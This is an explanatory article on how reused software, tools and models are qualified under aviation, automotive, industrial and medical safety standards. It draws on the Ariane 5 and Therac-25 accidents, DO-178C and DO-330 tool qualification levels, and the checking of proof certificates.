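# Qualification of reused components in safety-critical certification regimes

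## Why a component that was safe once must be judged again

Manufacturers of aircraft, cars, industrial plant and medical devices often carry code over from earlier products or buy it from suppliers. They may also design and test new products with tools and computer models from outside. A reused component is any software, tool or model that was built for one project, or for general sale, and is now used in another. Where a failure could injure people, the manufacturer has to show in writing that the component is fit for its new use, which engineers call qualification. Certification is separate, and means that an authority or an accredited body approves a product or a component.

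Years of trouble-free service might seem to settle the matter. Two accidents explain why the people who write safety standards do not let it.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European space launcher, veered off its path about 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the independent inquiry board's report, traced the loss to a function that Ariane 5 had inherited from Ariane 4 and did not need.

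An inertial reference system measures a launcher's attitude and movement, and the main computer uses these measurements to steer. Ariane 5 carried two such units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let this part keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a launch team could halt the countdown in its last seconds and resume without realigning the sensors. A fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more. One launch used the feature, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not benefit from the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that worked.

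The alignment function was still running 30 seconds into Ariane 5's flight. It computed horizontal bias, which grows with horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value passed the limit and the processor raised an error. The unit's specification required any such error to shut the processor down. The standby unit stopped first. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and put diagnostic data on the bus, which the main computer processed as flight data. The nozzles swung to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the launcher apart.

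The developers had searched the code for operations that could raise an error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload within an 80 per cent ceiling, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin. This reasoning held for Ariane 4, whose early trajectory could not drive horizontal bias to its limit. The Ariane 5 partners then agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault.

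### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and regulators' files. AECL and a French partner had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to older accelerators for convenience. Both machines kept their hardware interlocks and could have run without the computer. For the Therac-25, AECL reused program structure and subroutines from the Therac-6 and electron-beam routines from the Therac-20, but decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection and relied on software for much of it instead.

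In the spring of 1986, two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, received fatal radiation overdoses. Both times, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays instead of the prescribed electrons, then corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, about the time the machine needed to set its bending magnets. Leveson and Turner explain that the program checked for edits during this time only while a certain flag was on. The delay routine had to run several times but cleared the flag at the end of its first pass, so the program missed any later correction. One task had set the beam's operating parameters from the first entry, another had set the turntable from the corrected one, and the software apparently had no check to compare them. The first patient was prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that simulations after the accident put the dose at 16,500 to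 25,000 rads in less than a second.

The same fault was present in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the centre's Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then stopped for months. After the centre heard about the Tyler accidents, Borger found that the blown fuses coincided with certain editing sequences and that the bug was the same one as in the Therac-25. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 had kept the beam from turning on. Its harmless record therefore applied to the software combined with those circuits, but the Therac-25 reused the software without them.

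Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself, and that a clean rewrite may in many cases be safer than reuse. The second point is arguable, because a rewrite discards the evidence gathered on the old code and introduces new faults. Reuse was not the only cause of either accident. Leveson and Turner put as much weight on poor engineering practice and on the machine's dependence on software for safety, and the Ariane board found that the conversion error would not have destroyed the launcher without the order to shut down. But in both cases engineers relied on a fact about the software's old environment that was no longer true.

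### Failures, evidence and integrity levels

Engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure has a physical cause such as wear and strikes one unit at a time, unpredictably, so a spare unit is a good defence. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or code, and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. A spare with the same code does not protect against it, and the two Ariane units failed within a twentieth of a second of each other. Lions blamed the shutdown rule on the Ariane programme's habit of addressing only random hardware failures, for which it makes sense to switch off the broken unit and use the other. On flight 501, the rule shut down both units although their hardware was working.

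AECL made a related mistake in its 1983 safety analysis. The analysts excluded residual programming errors and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. They then assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Such a figure can make sense for a part that wears out. But a design fault causes a failure only when the conditions of use trigger it, so the probability of failure changes when the use changes. The probability that the horizontal bias fault would cause a failure was zero on Ariane 4 and close to one on Ariane 5.

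The standards grade the rigour of development because failure rates from design faults cannot be reliably predicted. This grade, called an integrity level, rises with the harm that a failure could cause. Level A is the strictest for aircraft software, but class A is the least strict for medical software. The level depends on the job the component does, so the same component may need a higher level in its next product.

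Developers support a claim of rigour with life-cycle data, which include the plans, requirements, designs, reviews, tests and change records they produce during development. A new user of a reused component may have no other evidence. The board found no reference in the Ariane source code to a justification for the three unprotected variables, which in effect hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The Therac-25's documentation was worse. One person had written its software over several years, documenting very little, and left AECL in 1986. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the software contained Therac-20 routines.

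This evidence is used in both verification, which checks an item against its specification, and validation, which checks it against how it will be used. Verification could not have saved Ariane 5, because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight came closer to validation, and the project had planned to include the real inertial units in them. In 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead, partly because the units would already be fully qualified as equipment. Lions accepted the project's reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that qualification alone, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for the new launcher.

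### Who answers for a reused component

Approving a component means accepting certain claims about it under stated conditions. That does not justify approving the whole product in its actual use, even when the component makes up nearly all of the product. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical device software (IEC, 2015) does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

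The firm that puts the new product forward is responsible for every component in it, including those it did not write. The supplier is responsible for the accuracy of what it has declared about the component and its limits. Responsibility is least clear at the specification, where these two duties meet. The supplier of the Ariane unit had followed its specification, and partners at several contractual levels had jointly chosen which variables to protect, so no single party was clearly responsible for the assumption that failed. The board asked for clear authority among the partners. It also thought that every mission-critical device should require a declaration of operating limits, since this would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5.

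### The regimes and their editions

Five bodies of rules matter most here. For aircraft, the American standards organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C on software and DO-330 on software tools. IEC 61508 covers industrial plant and is the basis for standards in other sectors. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 62304 covers medical software. For computational models used as evidence about medical devices, the main texts are V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both concern credibility, meaning trust in a model's predictions for a particular purpose.

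| Regime | Sector | Graded levels | Main route for reuse | Edition in force and revision status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | Aircraft | Software levels A (strictest) to E; tool qualification levels 1 (strictest) to 5 | The original development record, with an analysis of what has changed | Both 2011 |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial plant | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 (strictest) | A component with a safety manual, or a proven service record | 2010; third edition through its final vote, publication expected early 2027 |
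| ISO 26262 | Cars | Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D (strictest) | Qualification of the software component, or a proven service record | 2018; third edition in draft ballot |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Classes A to C (strictest) | Control of the harm that software of unknown provenance could do | 2006 with 2015 amendment; second edition in committee draft |
| Credibility rules (V&V 40, FDA guidance) | Models as evidence for medical devices | No fixed classes; rigour rises with the risk of relying on the model | A fresh judgement for each stated use | V&V 40: 2018; FDA guidance: 2023 |

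The revisions matter for reuse because a component's evidence was usually produced under an older edition of the standard than the one that applies to the new product. The revision of IEC 61508 is the furthest along. IEC (2026) closed the vote on Part 1 of the third edition on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the current edition (IEC, 2010) stays in force. The third edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, which an engineer must compare when using an off-the-shelf component. It also adds new wording and examples to the annex on proven-in-use arguments.

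For cars, ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on 14 October, running into January 2027, on the draft of Part 8, which contains the main reuse provisions. The 2018 edition (ISO, 2018) applies in the meantime. The draft exempts systems and components that were in production or under development before its publication date, so an old component can keep its existing evidence until someone changes it. Altering a released component requires a safety process scaled to the size of the alteration.

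The second edition of IEC 62304, the medical device software standard, is years away. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported in July 2026 that the working group had just under 1,500 comments to address on its 2025 draft and would issue a second committee draft next. The institute expected no final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace the three classes with two levels, the upper one combining classes B and C. If that change survives, manufacturers will have to check whether their records for class B components meet the requirements of the upper level. For now, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out, manufacturers cannot use the draft in place of the published edition to claim conformity.

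### World models as reused components

Researchers in the programme for guaranteed-safe AI want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause unacceptable harm. They need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces or checks a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. A shared library of world models would spare each project a great deal of repeated work, but a model taken from the library is a reused component like any other. Suppose a model was built for a range of speeds that a later system exceeds. The verifier could accept every step of the new proof, but the guarantee would still concern surroundings in which the system does not operate,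 much as the Ariane unit met a specification that did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. A fault in the model would also be systematic in the strict sense, and could undermine the proof in every project where the triggering conditions occur.

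## Trusting the development record: reused software in aircraft

Aviation authorities judge software mainly by how its developers built it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on a program's life-cycle data and approves the program only as part of a product, usually a whole aircraft or engine. A supplier can therefore reuse evidence from one aircraft on the next, but the FAA must approve the software again as part of the new aircraft.

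### Why the record counts for so much

Aviation requires failure rates too low to measure in advance. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) gives one possible derivation of the usual limit. In his example, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system could fail in 10 catastrophic ways. If none of these failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A test lasting 10⁹ hours would take 100 times the fleet's total flight hours.

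Developers therefore gather evidence that the software is correct. DO-178B, published in 1992, set 66 objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing them through to the code and tests. By Rushby's count, all 66 applied at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. DO-178C updated this scheme without replacing it. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must do more of the checking, a condition known in the standard as independence.

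Rushby credits Littlewood and others with an explanation of why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. The evidence supports a claim that the software contains no faults, and software without faults never fails, however long it runs. In the example above, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 1 per cent chance of happening at some point in the fleet's 10⁷ hours. Software that is 99 per cent likely to be free of faults is at least as likely to run for those hours without failing. DO-178C does not attach such a probability to any level, so the argument shows how a development record could justify trust but does not prove that it does. It still suits reuse, because freedom from faults, unlike a service record, does not depend on how often each input occurs.

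A fault in this sense is a departure from the requirements, and DO-178C does not cover whether the requirements are safe. The Ariane 5 inertial units met their requirements and still failed. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the argument that the standard leaves implicit. They found that safety follows from correctness only because a separate safety process gives the developers adequate requirements and the right software level. Either may change on a new aircraft, which is why the authority approves the installed system. EE Journal (2007) similarly warned buyers of operating systems that they still have to prove a product in the new system, even if the supplier calls it "certifiable".

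### What DO-178C asks when software moves

DO-178C covers reuse under the heading "previously developed software." The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists four cases: modifying the software, installing it in a different aircraft, changing its application or development environment, and upgrading a development baseline (an existing version and its records). One project can involve all four. The applicant, the manufacturer seeking approval, must also assess how any unresolved problem reports would affect the new use.

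A developer who modifies the software starts with a change impact analysis, which identifies the requirements, design, code and tests that the change affects and the checks to repeat. For a new aircraft, the safety process first determines what level the software needs in that aircraft. If the original level is high enough and the software is unchanged, the original approval can support the new one. If the level is too low, the applicant has to upgrade the baseline.

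A new environment can change software even if nobody edits it. A different code generator, or the same one with different options, may produce different code from the same design. If the processor is new, the applicant must identify which components and interfaces change and which hardware/software integration tests to repeat. Under DO-178C, the applicant should always expect to repeat some of these tests.

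### From level C to level A

Suppose a supplier developed a library at level C, for a system whose failure would be "major" but not catastrophic. A manufacturer now wants to use it at level A, where a failure could prevent safe flight and landing. The code may stay exactly as it is. Most of the work goes into evidence that level C did not require, and Holloway and Graydon's comparison of the levels supplies much of this list:

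| Evidence | What the supplier has from level C | What level A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, algorithms and source code | Reviews, possibly by the developers themselves | Reviews by people outside the development team |
| Fit with the target computer | No specific reviews of requirements or design | Three further objectives showing that requirements and design suit the computer |
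| Verifiability | Verifiable high-level requirements | Three further objectives, covering the detailed requirements, architecture and code |
| Test coverage of the code | Every statement | Every decision, and every condition within it, with an independent check |
| Compiled code | Tests against the requirements | Also, verification of any compiled code that does not trace directly to the source |
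| Tools that generate code | Qualification equivalent to TQL-3 | Qualification to TQL-1 |
| Control of records | Lighter change control for some documents | Stricter change control |

To meet the coverage requirement, the supplier may have to revise the software's requirements as well as its tests. If a line of code acts only when conditions A and B are both true, a single test with both true executes every statement. Checking both outcomes of the decision takes two tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: both true, only A true, and only B true.

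Testers must derive these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code they cover. Rushby points out that this works only if the requirements are detailed enough to have much the same branches as the code. The requirements for a level C library may be less detailed, so the supplier would have to write more. If the supplier writes them from the finished code, an old mistake could become a requirement.

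### Software approved under older editions

The FAA approved many systems under the first DO-178 (1982), DO-178A (1985) and DO-178B. Its circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), explains how applicants can reuse the software in those systems. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

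The applicant starts with the software's service history. If the software has caused safety-related difficulties, or has open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation, the applicant must plan how to resolve them. If audits have found weaknesses in the development process, the applicant must correct those before reusing the software.

The next step is to compare the software's original level with the level required today. DO-178A had three levels, and its level 2 satisfies today's levels B, C and D but not A. The first DO-178 classified software only as "critical", "essential" or "non-essential". "Essential" software qualifies for level B only if the authority has already accepted it at that level.

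Software that passes both checks and needs no changes can keep its original approval as the basis for the new installation, even if that approval dates from the 1980s. If it needs changes, its developers may still work to the old edition. Among other conditions, they must have maintained the original plans, processes and development environment, and they cannot claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. Otherwise they must bring their processes up to DO-178C. This leniency is reasonable in that a new edition does not make old evidence false, but it also means that two components at the same nominal level can be supported by quite different evidence.

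### Reusable software components

Until 2004, suppliers had no procedure for transferring accepted data directly from one company's project to another's. They had to resubmit the evidence each time, or trace it back to the original approval and justify it again. The FAA's advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) created one for products such as operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although it refers to DO-178B throughout.

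The component's developer must plan for reuse from the start. For each DO-178B objective, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, and lists the assumptions behind the claim and the work that remains. The developer cannot claim full credit if the integrator, the company that builds the component into a system, has to do any more work on the objective, even if the developer has specified that work exactly. The developer also supplies the requirements, design, code, test cases and results, interface descriptions and open problem reports, and an analysis of any behaviour that could harm the user's system. A developer who wants to keep the source code private can place it in escrow, but the FAA must be able to inspect it.

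The FAA accepts a reused component only as part of a product's certification. The first applicant to use the component has to check the developer's assumptions and complete the objectives the developer left unfinished. These typically include timing and memory analysis, tests on the target computer, and analysis of how the component exchanges data and control with other software. The applicant usually also has to trace the component to the system's requirements, because the developer wrote it for many systems. After approving the product, the FAA issues an acceptance letter that records the component's version, level, assumptions and limitations.

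A later applicant who uses the same version within those limits can rely on the accepted data without the FAA reviewing it again, unless a new concern arises. The applicant must still check the assumptions, investigate the component's service history, verify its performance on the new computer and meet every objective for the complete system. Functions that the first system used but the new one does not are a common problem. The applicant has to ensure that this code cannot switch on by accident, although on Ariane 5 engineers deliberately left such a function running.

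Several events can end the reliance:

- Any change to the component makes the letter invalid for the changed version, which must go through acceptance again as part of a project. The change impact analysis looks for harmful side effects, for example a timing margin below 10 per cent or a memory margin below 5 per cent.
- An unmet assumption, such as a different compiler setting, removes the credit for every objective that depended on it.
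- An airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition, may end the component's reusable status even if the FAA issued it for another company's system.

The developer must keep a list of everyone who uses the component, and the parties must agree on how to share reports of problems in service. Otherwise, a later user might never learn of a fault that another operator had found.

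### Modules on a shared computer

Integrated modular avionics lets many functions share a computing platform instead of each having its own computer. Partitioning keeps one application from corrupting another's memory or using up its processing time. Under RTCA's DO-297, an authority can accept such a system incrementally: first the modules and applications, then the assembled system, and finally its installation on the aircraft. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* lists AC 20-170 as the circular on approval under DO-297.

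Incremental acceptance saves work when one application changes, because the evidence for the others remains valid as long as the partitions keep them isolated. But accepting a module early does not approve it for flight. The final installation step is still necessary because only installation brings together the module, the actual components around it and the aircraft's own requirements.

### Why service history earns little credit alone

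Under AC 20-115D, a bad service history can delay reuse, but a good one does not replace the development record. DO-178C still lets an applicant seek credit for service history as an alternative method. The Differences Tool explains that the credit depends on how relevant the earlier service is, whether there is enough of it, and what problems occurred. The applicant must also address whether the error records are complete and agree on the approach with the authority. The FAA recommends that its engineers involve technical specialists whenever an applicant seeks this credit.

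These conditions are hard to meet. Most fleets cannot demonstrate a failure-rate target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a statistical limit that affects other industries too. Even after many hours of service, the part of the code that matters in the new use may never have run. Other equipment can also hide a fault, as the Therac-20's circuits did. Reviewers with access to the development record can at least examine code that earlier service never exercised.

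### Does a careful process predict reliability?

Critics object to the cost of this approach and to the lack of evidence that it works. Rushby's *Sufficient Evidence?* lists the high cost of certification and uncertainty about its value among the reasons for commissioning *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study whose sponsors included the FAA. The council described the cost of highly dependable software as often exorbitant and concluded that certification schemes had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. In its view, developers of dependable systems do far more reviewing, documenting and testing than others, but use the same underlying methods.

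The council's cost figures are weak evidence against DO-178B in particular. They include the finding that 11 of 16 major FAA acquisition projects ran over budget, but those projects were meant to modernise the national airspace system, not to certify software on board aircraft. Reuse could also spread the cost of certification over several products, though it is uncertain whether it saves enough. When AC 20-148 was new, *Reusable Software Components* (Aviation Today, 2005) reported that people were still weighing the method's cost against its unproven benefits.

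Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find little compelling evidence that DO-178C and similar standards work. DO-178C's objectives concern matters such as whether developers reviewed the requirements or reached a certain test coverage, and none of them measures safety or correctness directly. Aviation's good safety record does not prove that the standard works, because careful companies might follow it and also write safe software for other reasons. Nobody has measured the correlation between following the standard and writing safe software. A standard that suited older systems might also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

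Rushby's defence relies on the safety record. By 2011, nobody had attributed a passenger crash to software error. He thinks the standard's objectives are sound, but he also credits the industry's habits of learning from every accident, relying on experienced companies for most of the work, and changing designs slowly. In doing so he concedes much of the objection, because another industry would not acquire those habits by adopting DO-178C.

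The record also includes software failures that did not cause crashes. The National Research Council describes a Boeing 777 that in 2005 warned its pilot at the same time that it was flying too fast and that it might stall. The aircraft's inertial unit had recorded the failure of an accelerometer, but a software flaw kept the unit from rechecking the accelerometer after a restart.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so the crashes cast more doubt on the assumption that correct software is safe than on DO-178C's ability to produce correct software.

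The National Research Council, one of the critics, wanted developers to argue explicitly that each system was dependable, but it still expected every argument to draw on the development process as well as on tests and analysis. DO-178C does not state its argument explicitly. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed it, they could seldom find the reason for an objective. Experts broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and they agreed even less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another.

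Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC testing could serve: testing the code thoroughly, forcing developers to write detailed requirements, and exposing unreachable code. A supplier who replaced it with another form of thorough testing could lose the other two benefits without noticing. Reuse raises the same problem, because an engineer who does not know the purpose of an objective cannot easily tell whether moving the software to another aircraft has undermined it. Holloway and Graydon conclude that nobody can judge whether the evidence is adequate without the details of an actual project, so they see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products.

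## Qualifying software tools under DO-330

Aircraft developers use software tools to write code, test it and check it for errors. The tools are not installed on the aircraft, but a faulty one can introduce an error into the airborne software or miss one that is already there. DO-330 sets out how an applicant shows that a tool is dependable enough. Most tools are themselves reused components, because vendors sell the same compiler or analyser to many projects. DO-330 treats them much as the FAA treats reused airborne software. An applicant can reuse evidence from an earlier project, but each new project needs its own acceptance.

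### When a tool needs qualification

An applicant has to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) describes the aim as confidence at least equal to that of the activity the tool replaces. For example, a program that writes test procedures from test cases needs qualification unless engineers review every procedure, in which case their review meets the objective.

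How strict the qualification must be depends on the level of the airborne software and on what an error in the tool could do. DO-178C defines three criteria:

- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 applies if the tool could only fail to detect an error, but the applicant also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
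- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could only fail to detect an error and the applicant claims credit for nothing beyond the activity it automates.

Cofer and Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, both give the resulting tool qualification levels:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
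| Checks, and lets the applicant drop other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks, with no further credit (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a tool is substantially more demanding at TQL-4 than at TQL-5. Cofer explains that at TQL-4 and stricter levels, a tool must meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. At TQL-5, the user only has to show that the tool does what the project needs, and can do so without data from the tool's developer.

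DO-178B had only "development tools" and "verification tools", so criterion 2 was new. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, traces it to the principle that several overlapping checks should keep errors from reaching the aircraft. An applicant who drops one of those checks because of a tool's results is claiming that the tool would catch any error the check would have caught. At levels A and B, that claim needs stronger evidence.

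### A code generator and a static analyser at level A

A code generator that turns a graphical model of a flight-control function into source code falls under criterion 1, because its output becomes part of the airborne software, and it needs TQL-1. The tool's developer must write down every rule by which the generator translates a model, verify the rules and test their implementation. To prevent the generator from producing wrong code, the requirements must also state how it can fail and how it should respond. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise each function that the generator uses from outside components, such as file-handling routines.

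In return, the applicant can skip much of the review of the generated code. Pothon lists six DO-178C objectives for which a qualified generator can earn credit, with some limits. Engineers still have to analyse the generated code's worst-case execution time and stack use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. The qualification covers only the translation, so the generator will reproduce a mistake in the model. Cofer thought a qualified code generator "does not buy you much" for the effort.

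A cheaper option is to leave the generator unqualified and qualify a second tool that checks the generated code against the model. This checker cannot insert an error into the code, so TQL-5 may be enough. The checker must cover every objective that applies to the code, and the generator must not be able to interfere with it. The applicant must also consider whether a single error could affect both tools, for instance through a shared library.

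A static analyser examines source code without running it. If the applicant uses one to check that level A code follows the project's coding standard, the analyser could miss a violation but could not create one. It falls under criterion 3 and needs only TQL-5. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0* classifies the company's tool suite this way.

If the analyser can also show that no calculation in the code will overflow, and the applicant wants to drop some of the overflow tests, the analyser falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4. The applicant then needs more detail about the tool's architecture, requirements that describe every function of the tool, and evidence that it meets those requirements. If the vendor cannot supply this material, Pothon says the applicant can either produce the missing data or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the tests.

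### What a qualification kit can settle

The user of a tool first states in the project's certification plan why the tool needs qualification, at what level and for what credit. The user then writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do in this project. The developer builds the tool to meet them and verifies it. Finally, the user installs the tool where engineers will use it and validates it there by checking that the operational requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed and that the tool meets the project's needs.

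A commercial tool does not fit this sequence because the vendor developed it before the project existed. DO-330 therefore lets the vendor write a general set of operational requirements and verify the tool against them. The user then adds the project's needs and limits and validates the tool against the combined set.

Vendors sell their share of the evidence as a qualification kit, often with document templates and test cases for the user's share. Rapita Systems warns that kits generally do not cover every feature of a tool, so a buyer should check that the kit covers the features the project will use. MathWorks ties its kits to specific versions of its tools and expects users to adapt the documents to their projects.

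In aviation, a tool is qualified only for the system whose certification plan names it, so companies cannot use an already qualified tool in another system without further qualification work, although Pothon notes that they would like to. Even with a qualification kit, the user must decide what credit the project should claim and show that the tool works on the user's own computers. At every tool qualification level (TQL), the user must also analyse whether the tool's known problems matter for the project, which Pothon admits may be difficult if the vendor shares no data.

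### Reusing a qualified tool

A user can rely on an earlier qualification of an unchanged tool if the new project needs the same TQL or a less strict one. The tool's version, operational requirements, data and environment must all be the same as before.

If only the environment has changed, for example because the company bought new workstations, the user can handle the change without the vendor. The user shows that the vendor's test environment still represents the one in use, and re-examines the verification and validation done there. A change to the tool itself requires an impact analysis to identify what must be verified again.

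This last rule is hard to follow for tools that are released often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool for verifying software, describes an acute tension between rapid development and DO-330, because each release that changes what the tool can do may need requalification. The survey recommends qualifying one frozen version while research continues on another, and cites AbsInt's static analyser Astrée and AdaCore's GNAT Pro compiler as examples of this approach.

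The FAA generally lets users of tools already qualified under DO-178B keep the old qualification process, even when they change the tool, provided that the old level was high enough. The main exception is a verification tool that now needs TQL-4 because of criterion 2, which users must requalify under DO-330.

Service history may be more useful for tools than for airborne software. Pothon describes an applicant who qualifies an analyser at TQL-5 and keeps all the other checks. If the records from several projects show that one of those checks never found an error, the applicant could propose to drop it and use the service history to support the move to TQL-4. The argument is sensible, but the check may have found nothing because the earlier projects never contained the kind of error that only it would catch, rather than because the tool had already caught everything.

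### Tools for cars and industrial plant

ISO 26262 grades the chance that other work will catch a tool's error, which DO-330 treats as a yes-or-no matter. A car developer first judges the tool's impact, meaning whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or let one go undetected. The developer then estimates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect such an error. These two judgements give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. The name is confusing because a higher level means that the developer needs more confidence in the tool, rather than already having it.

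A tool with no impact, or one whose errors the process would very probably catch, gets level 1 and needs no qualification. A code generator could therefore need no qualification even in an ASIL D project if the developer tests all of its output thoroughly against the model. Without those tests, it would be level 3, and the developer would have to qualify it through, for instance, experience from earlier use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, or validation of the tool itself.

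IEC 61508 classifies tools by how they can affect the software. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a static analyser, can fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce a fault into the code. None of these classes corresponds to criterion 2, so an analyser stays in T2 even if its user relies on its results to drop tests.

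In both sectors, tool vendors commonly obtain certificates from independent bodies such as Germany's TÜV organisations. ISO 26262 allows a vendor to qualify a tool separately from any particular car, as long as the user later confirms that the result holds for the intended use. Plant engineers already buy certified components with stated limits, and they can buy certified tools the same way. Aviation has no equivalent certificate because the authority approves the aircraft or engine and considers the tools as part of that approval.

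The buyer of a certified tool still has to use the certified version and follow the conditions in its manual, much as an aircraft developer does with a qualification kit. But an outside assessor has already judged the vendor's evidence before the car or plant project begins, while an aircraft developer has to wait for the authority to judge it.

### Qualifying a prover

Formal methods tools prove mathematically that a design or program has a stated property. A prover used in this way can miss an error in the software but cannot introduce one. It therefore needs qualification at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if the applicant uses the proof to justify dropping other work on level A or B software.

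According to Cofer, researchers tend to think tool qualification requires much more than it does. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires evidence that the underlying method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. Peer-reviewed papers usually provide this evidence. Tool qualification covers the soundness of the program that implements the method, and at TQL-5 the expected evidence is a set of test cases. Cofer did not want stricter requirements, because they would discourage developers from using these tools. But tests are weak evidence for a prover, whose main advantage is that it covers the cases tests leave out.

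Few formal methods tools had ever gone through qualification when NASA, with the FAA's encouragement, paid for a trial. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried it out between 2014 and 2016. They used Kind 2, an open-source model checker, a program that determines whether a system can ever reach a state that violates a given property. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer et al., 2017) examines two approaches. One was to qualify Kind 2 itself, for which the team produced a full package of documents. The other was to have Kind 2 produce a proof of each result and to qualify only the program that checks the proof. The qualification was simulated, so the study shows that the work is feasible but not that an authority would accept it.

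### Why a small checker helps

When a model checker finds a violation, it usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that engineers can replay. When it finds none, most model checkers return only a verdict. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* explains that the tool adds a certificate to the verdict, because its algorithms are complex enough to contain mistakes. In the simplest case, the certificate is a condition φ on the state of the system for which three statements hold:

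- I(s) ⇒ φ(s)
- φ(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ φ(s′)
- φ(s) ⇒ P(s)

Here I describes the initial states, T the possible steps from a state s to the next state s′, and P the property to prove. The system starts in a state where φ holds, and every step preserves φ. Since φ guarantees P, the system can never violate P.

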